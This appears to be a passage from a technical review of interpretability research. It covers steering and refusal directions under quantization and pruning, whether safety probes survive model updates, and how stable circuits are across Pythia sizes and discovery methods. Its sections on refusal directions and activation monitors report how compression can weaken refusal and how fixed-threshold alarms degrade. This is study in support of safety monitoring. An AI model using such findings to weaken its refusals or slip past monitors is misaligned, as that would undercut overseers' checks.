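Makarov tested NF4 versions of Gemma and Granite with steering fitted at full precision and with steering refitted on the NF4 models' own activations. The 24 comparisons covered the plain vector and three clustered maps, each at three strengths in both models. Reusing the full-precision steering did not leave significantly more toxicity than refitting in any comparison. For the plain vector, the 95% intervals limit any extra toxicity from reuse to 14% of what remains after steering. That is less than 0.01 at the highest strength, where the plain vector reduced average toxicity from 0.167 to 0.025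 in Gemma and from 0.213 to 0.050 in Granite.

The exception was a map that has 32 clusters but pushes all tokens almost equally. Unexpectedly, its refitted version left significantly more toxicity in four of six comparisons. This may be due to chance, because Makarov refitted each map only once and maps of this type are unstable. At full precision, restarting the clustering from another random seed changed their average push by 12–29%.

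The next table shows how much less toxicity remained with the selective map than with the plain vector at the highest strength. In each comparison, the map and the vector were fitted and applied in the same way.

| Condition | Gemma-2-2B | Granite-3.1-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 39% less | 61% less |
| 8 bits, reused | 29% less | 60% less |
| 4 bits, reused | 46% less | 56% less |
| 4 bits, refitted | 36% less | 57% less |

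The selective map keeps its advantage in every condition, and refitting it brings no clear gain. Refitting did better on one measure, as Granite's text was slightly more repetitive when Makarov reused the selective map at medium strength.

The vectors' geometry is consistent with these results. The plain vector, computed from averages over whole comments, had a cosine similarity to its full-precision version of 0.993 to 0.996 under NF4 and at least 0.9998 at 8 bits. NF4 moved the vector by 11–13% of its length, and Makarov estimates that using an entirely new set of comments would move it by a similar amount. So a developer who would accept a vector computed from different comments has little reason to reject the NF4 vector.

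Makarov didn't run an equivalence test for reuse, and finding no significant difference doesn't establish equivalence. The study covers only one behavior, continuations of at most 50 tokens, and models much smaller than those of Bhandari and Wade. The toxicity classifier's training data came from the same collection as the comments used for the vectors. This overlap could exaggerate how well steering works, but it should affect reused and refitted vectors alike.

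As with Mistral's math scores, quantization changed the unsteered models. Their average toxicity rose by 12% in the 4-bit Granite and by 8% in the 4-bit Gemma, although the Gemma increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests. A vector that works equally well at both precisions can therefore still leave the 4-bit model more toxic.

### Refusal after pruning and quantization

Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for this direction in compressed versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

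Researchers looked for a direction that controls refusal in compressed models. They computed the difference between mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, at every layer and at several token positions after the request. They then picked the direction that controlled refusal best on separate prompts. Every compressed model still had a single direction that controlled refusal. For example, adding this direction to the activations of compressed Llama-2 models made them refuse harmless prompts too.

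The table shows where Chhabra and Khalili found the best direction and its cosine similarity to the original model's direction. Positions count back from the end of the prompt. Wanda pruning needs sample text to decide which weights to remove, and they used either general instructions or harmful requests that the model had declined.

| Model | Layer | Position | Cosine with original |
|---|---|---|---|
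| Llama-2-7B, original | 14 | Last | 1 |
| LLM.int8() | 14 | Last | 0.996 |
| AWQ | 14 | Last | 0.996 |
| Wanda, general text | 14 | Fifth from last | 0.539 |
| Wanda, refusal text | 12 | Fifth from last | 0.351 |
| Magnitude pruning | 12 | Fifth from last | 0.337 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 12 | Fifth from last | 1 |
| LLM.int8() | 12 | Fifth from last | 0.990 |
| AWQ | 12 | Fifth from last | 0.994 |
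| Wanda, general text | 12 | Fifth from last | 0.902 |
| Wanda, refusal text | 13 | Fifth from last | 0.732 |

Quantization left the selected layer and position unchanged and barely changed the steering direction. Pruning usually changed the layer or position. However, the lowest cosine similarities come from comparing directions at different layers or positions, which might differ even within the original model. In the one pruned model where the layer and position stayed the same, the cosine similarity was 0.902. The choice of layer and position may also be less stable than it appears, because a small disturbance can change which candidate ranks first when several work almost equally well.

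Chhabra and Khalili report using 128 prompts per group to get the cosine of 0.996. Varshney misses this number, arguing that the cosine can't count as evidence of preservation because the number of prompts is unknown. Varshney measured $\rho$ only in a smaller model and offers two ways of extending it to Llama-2's width. With 128 prompts, the formula gives an expected cosine between halves of the prompt set of 0.967 or 0.987, depending on the extension. Both are below 0.996, so quantization probably moved this direction less than a change of prompts would.

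The result may apply only to 8-bit quantization. Chhabra and Khalili give a compression rate of 50% for every method, which would mean they used 8-bit weights for AWQ too, although developers mostly use AWQ at 4 bits. Varshney found a cosine of 0.965 at 4 bits, but with a smaller model and a simpler quantizer, so the effect of 4-bit AWQ on the direction is still unknown.

Chhabra and Khalili also propose a way to strengthen refusal in pruned models, which they call AIRD. It changes the matrices that write a layer's attention and MLP outputs to the residual stream:

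$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top} W$$

The term $r r^{\top} W$ is the part of the layer's output that lies along $r$, the original model's refusal direction, so the change amplifies that part. The method uses an $\alpha$ of 0.01 for MLP matrices and 0.02 for attention matrices. In most tests, the pruned models then complied with fewer harmful requests, with relative reductions of up to 41%, while accuracy on five general benchmarks changed by at most 2 points. This suggests that pruned models still respond to the original direction even when their own best direction is different. Comparing these results with the same change made along the pruned model's own direction would show whether reusing the original direction is better than refitting it.

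Chhabra and Khalili conclude that quantized models are safer than pruned ones because they keep the original direction. But they measured responses to harmful requests only in the original and pruned models, so their evidence about how quantized models behave is indirect. Varshney cites a 2026 study by Kadadekar in which refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 percentage points at 4 bits while output quality held up. Keeping the original direction therefore doesn't guarantee that a quantized model will still refuse as often.

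Describing refusal as a single direction may also be too simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for different sets of requests and compares the features they share. Quantization could change the direction for one kind of request without changing the direction averaged over many kinds.

Varshney directly tested whether a refusal direction computed at full precision can be reused after quantization, generating 45,000 responses with the direction applied at three precisions. Varshney withheld the refusal rates because the automatic check for refusals had not been compared with human judgment. An earlier version of the check had mistakenly counted some answers as refusals, such as an apology saying that the user forgot to attach a text.

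### Using a direction as an alarm

The company in the opening example wants to read a direction rather than add one, and the evidence on reuse is broader for reading. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B at 16 bits and applied them unchanged to updated versions of the same models. The probes detected harmful requests, personal data, and high-stakes situations, and distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

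Across 840 combinations of quantized model, probe, layer and training sample, the median change in AUC ranged from −0.002 for LLM.int8() and NF4 to −0.006 for a method with 8-bit weights and activations. After quantization, 1.9% of the probes lost 0.05 or more in AUC, compared with 43–54% after fine-tuning, so further training is much more likely than quantization to degrade a reused probe.

Like the correlation scores for SAE features, AUC can fail to reflect changes that affect an alarm with a fixed threshold. In a constructed example by Varshney, shifting every score by the same amount lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 55.0% without changing the AUC. Resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. When the signal shrank relative to the noise instead, resetting the threshold recovered only 17–37%. A developer can check which has happened by running both versions of the model on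 the same prompts and plotting one set of scores against the other.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) measured how far 4-bit rounding moved Qwen2.5-3B along the original refusal direction at the start of a reply. The model moved 0.80 units away from refusal in a setting where its behavior changed, and 1.42 units in a setting where its behavior stayed the same. Position along the direction was therefore a poor predictor of the 4-bit model's behavior.

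Coarser rounding of activations can disturb the direction much more. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) rounded the keys and values that a model stores for earlier tokens to 3 bits, using one step size for the whole tensor. The error along the refusal direction was 8.2 times as large in Qwen2.5-7B as in Mistral-7B, largely because Qwen's outliers made the step larger. The steering studies above kept activations at 8 bits or more, so they don't cover models with 3-bit caches or W4A4 models.

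## The same circuits in Pythia models of different sizes

Models of different sizes are harder to compare than a model and its compressed copy, partly because they often differ in training data as well. The Pythia models share the same training data, so researchers often use them to test whether a circuit from a small model also exists in a larger one. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found much the same mechanisms in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although it tested only easy tasks.

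### What the Pythia models share

For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained eight models on the same text in the same order. Each model trained on about 300 billion tokens, in batches of about 2.1 million. The team released 154 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for each model, so researchers can compare different sizes at points where the models have trained on exactly the same text.

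| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads | Learning rate (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 48 | 10.0 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 144 | 6.0 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 384 | 3.0 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 128 | 3.0 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 | 2.0 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 1.6 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 1.2 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 1,440 | 1.2 |

The models still differ in more than size. Larger ones were trained with lower learning rates, and they don't always have more attention heads. Pythia-1B, for example, has fewer than Pythia-160M. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) leaves Pythia-1B out of its comparisons, partly because it is the only model in the suite trained in BF16. The paper also notes that the models it compares are not matched in loss or compute.

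The idea that the same mechanism appears at every model size predates Pythia. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 models and found that induction heads form during a short phase early in training in every one with more than one layer. Their evidence that these heads are the main way models learn from the prompt is causal for small models but only correlational for large ones.

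### How EAP-IG finds a circuit

Tigges and colleagues chose four tasks that even small models can do. Each prompt has a corrupted version that should change the answer.

| Task | Prompt | Expected answer | Change in the corrupted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" over "John" | The second "John" becomes "Mary" |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" over "she" | The name becomes a woman's |
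| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | 33–99 over 00–32 | "1732" becomes "1701" |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" over "is" | "keys" becomes "key" |

Circuit finding represents a model as a network of nodes (its attention heads and MLP layers) joined by edges. An edge from node $u$ to a later node $v$ stands for the part of $v$'s input that comes from $u$. The most accurate way to measure an edge's importance is to patch it with its value from the corrupted prompt and see how the answer changes. But this takes a separate run for every edge, and Tigges and colleagues wanted circuits for many checkpoints of many models.

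Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge from a few runs. It first runs the clean and the corrupted prompt and records how much each node's output changes between them. It then computes a gradient for each receiving node, which measures how strongly the task score $M$ responds to a small change in that node's input. Multiplying the two gives the edge's estimated effect:

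$$\mathrm{EAP}(u \to v) = \left(a_u^{\text{corr}} - a_u^{\text{clean}}\right) \cdot \nabla_v M(x^{\text{clean}})$$

Here $a_u$ is the output of node $u$, and $x$ is the prompt as a sequence of token vectors.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that this estimate fails where $M$ is locally flat. Suppose $M$ equals a head's output up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger outputs, and the head outputs 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching the edge would lower $M$ from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

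EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced, averages the gradient over $m$ blends of the two prompts:

$$\mathrm{EAP\text{-}IG}(u \to v) = \left(a_u^{\text{corr}} - a_u^{\text{clean}}\right) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left(x^{\text{corr}} + \tfrac{k}{m}\left(x^{\text{clean}} - x^{\text{corr}}\right)\right)$$

In the example, suppose the head's output changes in proportion to the blend. With five blends, the output takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. Only the first value is on the slope, where the gradient is 1. The gradient is 0 at the other four, so the average gradient is 0.2 and the edge's score is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. With more blends, the score approaches the true effect of −1.

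Tigges and colleagues then kept the edges with the largest absolute scores and gave every other edge its value from the corrupted prompt. They used binary search to look for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance, trying sizes from one edge to 5% of all edges. Binary search assumes that adding edges never makes a circuit worse, but some heads make the right answer less likely, so the result may not be the smallest possible circuit. The threshold also leaves up to 20% of performance unexplained, and Tigges and colleagues say there is no definitive way to check whether a circuit is complete.

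### When each type of head appears

All the models except Pythia-70M ended training with about the same performance on each task. Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn the tasks any faster. On the indirect object task, models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned at about the same rate as the 160M model.

To explain this, Tigges and colleagues tested the heads in each circuit for four kinds of behavior. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion training tokens, and successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", appeared at around the same time. Name mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Copy suppression heads, which lower the probability of words that have already occurred, appeared over a similar period but at varying speeds. Each kind of head appeared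 just before or together with the ability it supports.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found heads in Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M that may help the models tell apart the senses of an ambiguous word. The heads started to form at similar times in both models.

This timing is approximate because the public checkpoints around the time induction heads form are at 512, 1,000 and 2,000 steps, or about 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. Heads in two models could therefore form at token counts that differ by a factor of almost two and still first appear at the same checkpoint. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) found these checkpoints too far apart for studying how induction heads form and trained a new Pythia-14M, saving it every 100 steps.

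The shared timing may also come from the way EleutherAI trained the models. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size and the context length (the number of tokens in each training sequence) and measured when induction heads began to form. Model size did not significantly improve their predictions. For a batch of $B$ sequences of $C$ tokens each, the heads start to form after about

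$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

training tokens. Every Pythia model used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, which gives about 0.8 billion tokens. This is earlier than Tigges and colleagues report, perhaps because the formula marks the point where the heads' scores begin to rise. A batch of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens gives only 46 million. A token count from Pythia is therefore a poor guide to when the same heads form in a model with a different batch size, even if the two models are equally large.

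Tigges and colleagues suggest another explanation, that models learn the most frequently useful skills first. All Pythia models were trained on the same data, so they would learn these skills in the same order. The two explanations are compatible, and both depend on choices that EleutherAI held constant across sizes.

### Stable algorithm, changing heads

Within a single model, heads can lose their roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, head 9 in layer 5, lost that behavior near the end of training, just as head 0 in layer 11 became better at it. The model's performance stayed roughly the same throughout. A list of the heads in a circuit can therefore be wrong for a later checkpoint of the same model.

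Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm for the indirect object task changed too. They first worked out the circuit in the fully trained Pythia-160M. It has the same three steps as the GPT-2 small circuit: detecting the repeated name, S-inhibition and producing the answer. In the last step, copy suppression heads work alongside the name movers and directly lower the repeated name's logit without depending on the S-inhibition heads.

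For each of these three steps, they measured how much of the work the expected types of heads did. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only the connections from some heads to others, and computed

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{effect of the expected heads on the next step}}{\text{effect of all heads that could influence it}}$$

The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, where name movers and copy suppression heads produce the answer. They stayed stable after the circuit formed, even when individual heads changed roles. They were also high in the larger models, up to 2.8B, but Pythia-70M never learned the task.

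Unlike the larger models, Pythia-160M used no duplicate token heads. It relied on induction heads for the repetition signal instead, so every model had the step from repetition to S-inhibition, although the heads responsible for it varied.

The scores are better evidence that the models share the outline of the algorithm than that they share its details. A score just above 50% means that heads of unknown type account for almost half of the effect. The test for the first step was also fairly lenient, since a head counted as an induction or duplicate token head if its score for that behavior was above average and its attention pattern looked right. Tigges and colleagues identified the heads again at every checkpoint, so a stable score means that the same types of heads produced the effect, but not necessarily the same individual heads.

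The effect of a head type can also differ between model families. Heads that suppress repeated words hurt performance in the original GPT-2 small circuit because they made the correct name less likely, but in Pythia they helped by making the wrong name less likely. According to Tigges and colleagues, both names are already likely when these heads act, and the heads suppress the one that has occurred more often.

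### Larger models have larger circuits

Circuits had more nodes in larger models. The correlation between a model's size and its average number of circuit nodes was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for the indirect object and subject-verb tasks, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. Tigges and colleagues conclude that larger models spread the same roles over more heads instead of making each head more specialized.

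These correlations come from at most six models. With six, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the greater-than result does. Circuits might also grow simply because larger models have more heads to choose from. Pythia-1B could help test this, because it has more parameters than Pythia-160M but fewer heads (128 versus 144). If its circuits are about as small as Pythia-160M's, the number of heads probably matters more than the number of parameters.

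Xu found that the share of attention heads with an identifiable function was similar in Pythia-160M (27 of 144, or 19%) and Pythia-410M (65 of 384, or 17%). This suggests that the number of specialized heads may grow in proportion to the total. But Xu only tried to classify the top 21% of heads in each model, ranked by a spectral measure, so neither share could have exceeded 21%. A better test would classify every head in both models.

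Circuits in larger models also changed less from checkpoint to checkpoint, as measured by the overlap between their nodes. Researchers disagree about whether this overlap is the right way to compare circuits, as the next section explains.

A circuit found in a small model is probably a good guide to which types of heads to look for in a larger model, but not to how many there will be.

### Limits of the founding study

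Tigges and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to tasks that small models can't solve, because harder tasks allow a greater variety of algorithms. This restriction is serious because a shared mechanism seems most likely on tasks that nearly all sizes perform equally well. They studied only one model family and didn't search for circuits in the 6.9B and 12B models because of the compute required. They tracked the algorithm across checkpoints and sizes only for the indirect object task. For the greater-than task, they briefly checked that Pythia's circuit resembled the known one, and for the other two tasks they checked that the circuits consisted mainly of MLP layers.

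The study also used only one training run per size, so Pythia-160M's lack of duplicate token heads could be due to its size or to chance in that run. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) argues that researchers should check whether a circuit recurs in models trained from different random initializations before relying on it.

### Other random seeds

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more Pythia models at each of five sizes from 14M to 410M parameters, bringing the total to ten runs per size. Each new run had a different random seed, which changed both the starting weights and the order of the data.

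To compare how the models develop, van der Wal and colleagues trained probes to read seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, from the activations at different checkpoints. The probes' scores followed nearly the same course at every size, with an average correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.98 for how efficiently the activations encoded the information and 0.94 for how fast the probes changed between checkpoints. Any two curves that start low, rise at about the same step and then level off will correlate strongly, so high values are easy to get here. Larger models also ended with higher probe scores, a difference that correlation doesn't measure.

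Individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to compare the multiple-choice answers of models that differed only in seed. Agreement settled at about 0.5. Two of the ten 410M runs also had sudden jumps in training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. A researcher who had only one of those two runs could easily mistake its weaknesses for an effect of size.

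Researchers should therefore attribute a difference between two models to size only if it is larger than the usual difference between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues didn't look for circuits in PolyPythias, but a researcher could use its ten runs of Pythia-160M to check whether the missing duplicate token heads are typical of that size. The suite has no additional seeds for models above 410M.

### Similar behavior with different internals

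Models of all sizes also go through similar phases of behavior. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared 1,418 checkpoints, including Pythia models from 14M to 12B. Early in training, a model's predictions mostly follow how common each word is. They then come to resemble the statistics of word pairs, then three-word sequences, and so on. Word frequency, these sequence statistics and a word's similarity in meaning to its context together explained up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities models gave to words. Larger models moved further from the statistics of short sequences.

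Going through the same phases is weak evidence that models share circuits, because Michaelov and colleagues also found these phases in Mamba and RWKV, two architectures that don't use attention heads like Pythia's. They trained Pythia, Mamba and RWKV models of about 160M parameters on the same text, and the models' word probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.93 at every checkpoint from step 80 onward. Models with quite different components can evidently make very similar predictions.

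### Distracting context

Some behavior changes considerably with size, even within Pythia. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how strongly a distracting word in the context attracts a model. They put a short text before a factual prompt such as "The capital of Germany is" and recorded the change in the logit of a wrong answer that occurs in that text:

$$\Delta_d = \mathrm{logit}(d \mid \text{context}) - \mathrm{logit}(d \mid \text{no context})$$

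A positive value means the context makes the distractor $d$ more likely to win. The table shows the average change for the smallest and largest Pythia models in the study.

| Context | Example | Distractor | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | "Munich" | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| Related fact | "The capital of France is Paris." | "Paris" | 4.78 | 3.69 |
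| Unrelated fact | "Dolphins are mammals." | "mammals" | 2.09 | 2.72 |
| Random word | "Telescope." | "Telescope" | 1.68 | 2.78 |

As the Pythia models got larger, the pull of false answers fell by more than half, while the pull of random words rose by about two thirds. Kukreja and colleagues fitted a power law to each trend and estimated that doubling the number of parameters lowers the pull of false answers by about 16% and raises that of random words by about 11%. Each trend had the same direction in a second model family, Cerebras-GPT.

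Raw logits can be hard to compare between models because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the predictions. But the context's effect on the right answer's logit differed by less than 0.5 between the two models in all four conditions, so a general shift in logits doesn't explain the two largest changes.

Larger models were less distracted by text about the kind of fact the question asks about and more distracted by everything else. Kukreja and colleagues describe this as a contrast between meaningful and meaningless context, but relevance to the question fits better. "Dolphins are mammals", in the third row, is meaningful and true, yet it distracted larger models more.

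The study didn't examine the models' internals, so it doesn't contradict the finding that Pythia models share circuits. Both sizes could have the same copying heads, with a stronger effect in the larger model, where another mechanism might counteract them when the text is relevant. Gupta and colleagues' ablations, described earlier, also suggest that the balance between components changes with size, since Pythia-12B made up for much less of the damage to its heads than Pythia-410M did.

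Researchers therefore need to measure the strength of an effect again in the larger model, even if the circuit seems to be the same. Someone who assumed that Pythia-12B behaves like Pythia-410M would overestimate the pull of false answers by a factor of more than two and underestimate the pull of random words by about 40%. To find out whether the circuits also differ, a researcher could ablate the induction heads in both models and measure how much of each pull disappears.

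## Different circuits that compute the same thing

A difference between two models' circuits means little if repeating the search on one model changes the circuit just as much. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran EAP-IG on 100 random resamples of the same prompts. Pairs of circuits for the same model and task had an average Jaccard index of 0.561 across three models and three tasks. For two circuits of equal size, that means sharing about 72% of their edges. The index was 0.790 with fresh sets of prompts, so how much the circuits vary depends on the resampling method. Circuits varied more in Llama-3.2-1B than in GPT-2 small.

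Changing the search method matters even more. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports an index of only 0.23 between two methods' circuits for the same task, compared with 0.56 between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. Differences between published circuits found with different methods may therefore reflect the methods more than the models.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether such differences affect what the circuits compute. They concluded that the circuits they compared compute the same thing, but some of their tests are weaker than they seem.

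### How ACDC prunes a model

Makou and colleagues mainly used ACDC, the automated search that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Like EAP-IG, ACDC needs a corrupted version of each prompt.

1. Start with every edge of the model in the circuit, and go through the components from the output back to the input.
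2. For each edge into a component, temporarily replace the value it carries with the value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's.
4. If this distance grows by less than a threshold $\tau$, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, put it back.

As a formula, ACDC removes an edge if

$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

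where $G$ is the full model, $H$ is the current circuit and $H_{\text{new}}$ is the circuit without that edge. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

The circuit ACDC finds can depend on the order in which it tests edges. Suppose edges A and B carry the same signal and either one is enough. ACDC removes whichever edge it tests first, because the other still carries the signal, and then has to keep the remaining one. In toy networks small enough to search exhaustively, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that each reproduced the network's behavior without error.

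Search order also affects which circuits are found in real models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed only the arbitrary order in which ACDC visits the heads within each layer of GPT-2. The resulting circuits for the names task had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges were in all of them.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied how common the words were. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, so the model should continue with the target whether the words are rare or common. The corrupted version replaces the repeated five words with other random ones.

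The words come from four frequency bands, based on counts in Pythia's training data, and a control condition mixes the bands. Running ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with fresh words, gave 75 circuits. The table shows how much the circuits overlap (Jaccard index) and how accurate they are when every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted value.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
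|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In Pythia-1.4B, a rare-word circuit and a common-word circuit overlap by about 0.37. Two circuits from the same frequency band overlap by only 0.385, so nearly all of the difference comes from repeating the search. The low overlap is therefore weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways. The small remaining gap is statistically reliable in all five models, so word frequency slightly affects which edges ACDC keeps.

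Overlap was much lower in the larger models. Tigges and colleagues found that circuits were more stable in larger models, but they compared components across checkpoints, and two circuits can contain the same components but connect them differently.

### Do the circuits do the same job?

The best evidence that different circuits compute the same thing is in the last two columns of the table, where circuits lose an average of only 1 to 3 points on words from other conditions. One loss was larger than these averages: in Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rarer words, while circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, because the rare-word circuits have more edges and include most of what the others need.

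They also think that a circuit's small advantage on its own band comes from how they ablate edges, because the advantage was no longer significant when they replaced activations with zeros or averages. This isn't convincing, because the circuits of the three largest models hardly worked at all with zeros. The advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points with averages, which is larger than before but too variable to be significant. Some real specialization is still possible.

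The paper's main test of transfer adds each band's "specific" edges to the edges that all five conditions share. Adding them raised accuracy in other conditions by 81–97% as much as in the band itself. However, the gains equal the gap in accuracy between the shared edges and the full circuits, so the test seems to have added every edge that wasn't in all five conditions, not just those unique to one band. If so, it mostly repeats the comparison in the table.

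Edges found in most conditions preserve much more of the circuit's accuracy than only those found in every condition. The edges found in all five conditions (the strict core) kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. In the four models above 70M, the edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap. Redundancy would produce this pattern, because a search would rarely find the same route every time if several were equivalent. The strict core still included the expected copying components. In Pythia-1.4B, it contained all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head.

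Makou and colleagues also took the residual stream at the last token of one prompt, inserted it into a run on a prompt from another band, and checked whether the model gave the first prompt's answer. This swap worked at least 94% of the time in the four larger models, and swaps within a band worked no better. These figures are from the layer where swapping worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models and a late one in the other two. By then the model has largely computed the answer, so the swap shows that both bands represent the answer in the same format, but not that the model computed it in the same way.

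### Can two circuits have almost nothing in common?

Chen and colleagues dispute that there is a common core. They searched GPT-2 repeatedly for circuits that still solve the names task when every other edge is set to zero, and penalized each new circuit for reusing edges. Two of these circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, were 100% accurate and shared only 96 edges. Across 20 such searches, only 11 edges were in every circuit.

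Their own checks cast doubt on whether these circuits work independently in the full model. Removing the first circuit leaves 93% of the second one's edges in place, yet the model then chooses the right name only 46% of the time, which is about chance. So either the 96 shared edges are essential or the rest of the model interferes.

Chen and colleagues also found three edges that solve 86.7% of examples on their own. Removing any one of them from the full model has almost no effect, which they take as evidence that no edge is essential. But removing any two of them cuts accuracy to about 31%, so the three look more like a small core with some redundancy. They did find accurate circuits without any of the three edges, but only after treating the two possible name orders as separate tasks.

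Different groups of neurons can also have the same effect on a model's answer. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar, in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Overwriting 12 selected neurons with their values from the first step's question made the models prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. If a quantized copy seems to use different neurons, those neurons may already have been an alternative in the original model.

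### Keeping whole components or single edges

A circuit's score also depends on which edges, or connections between components, the test leaves active. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges in the circuit, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. If a head sends its output to 50 later components and the circuit includes one of those edges, source-level evaluation keeps all 50.

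Makou and colleagues scored the strict core at both the source level and the edge level. Source-level accuracy was 22 percentage points higher in Pythia-70M and 85 points higher in Pythia-1.4B, where edge-level accuracy was only about 12%. Source-level scores are reasonable evidence about which heads matter, but not about how the heads connect. These scores can also make an incomplete circuit look complete, especially in a larger model.

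### Tests that do find a difference

The results for the frequency bands are informative only if these tests can detect a difference, so Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing most of the attention heads harmed only copying, and removing the matching MLP layers harmed only the memorized answers, which confirmed that the rules used different components.

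In these six models, the average overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Circuits were 99.9% accurate on their own rule and 57.7% accurate on the other rule. The tests can therefore detect a clean split between attention and MLP layers. A subtler split in a model trained on ordinary text would be harder to find.

The main result also held for subject-verb agreement, tested with another 75 circuits. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as repeated extractions from one band. Circuits did at most 1.9 points better on their own band, and the difference was significant only in Pythia-410M. Rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger here, and in four of the five models they no longer transferred better than common-word ones. This supports the explanation that rare-word circuits had transferred better because they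 were larger.

Other changes to the input have larger effects than changes in word frequency. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and tested each variant's circuit on other variants. They used GPT-2 small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Result for a pair of variants | Number of pairs | Median edge overlap |
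|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

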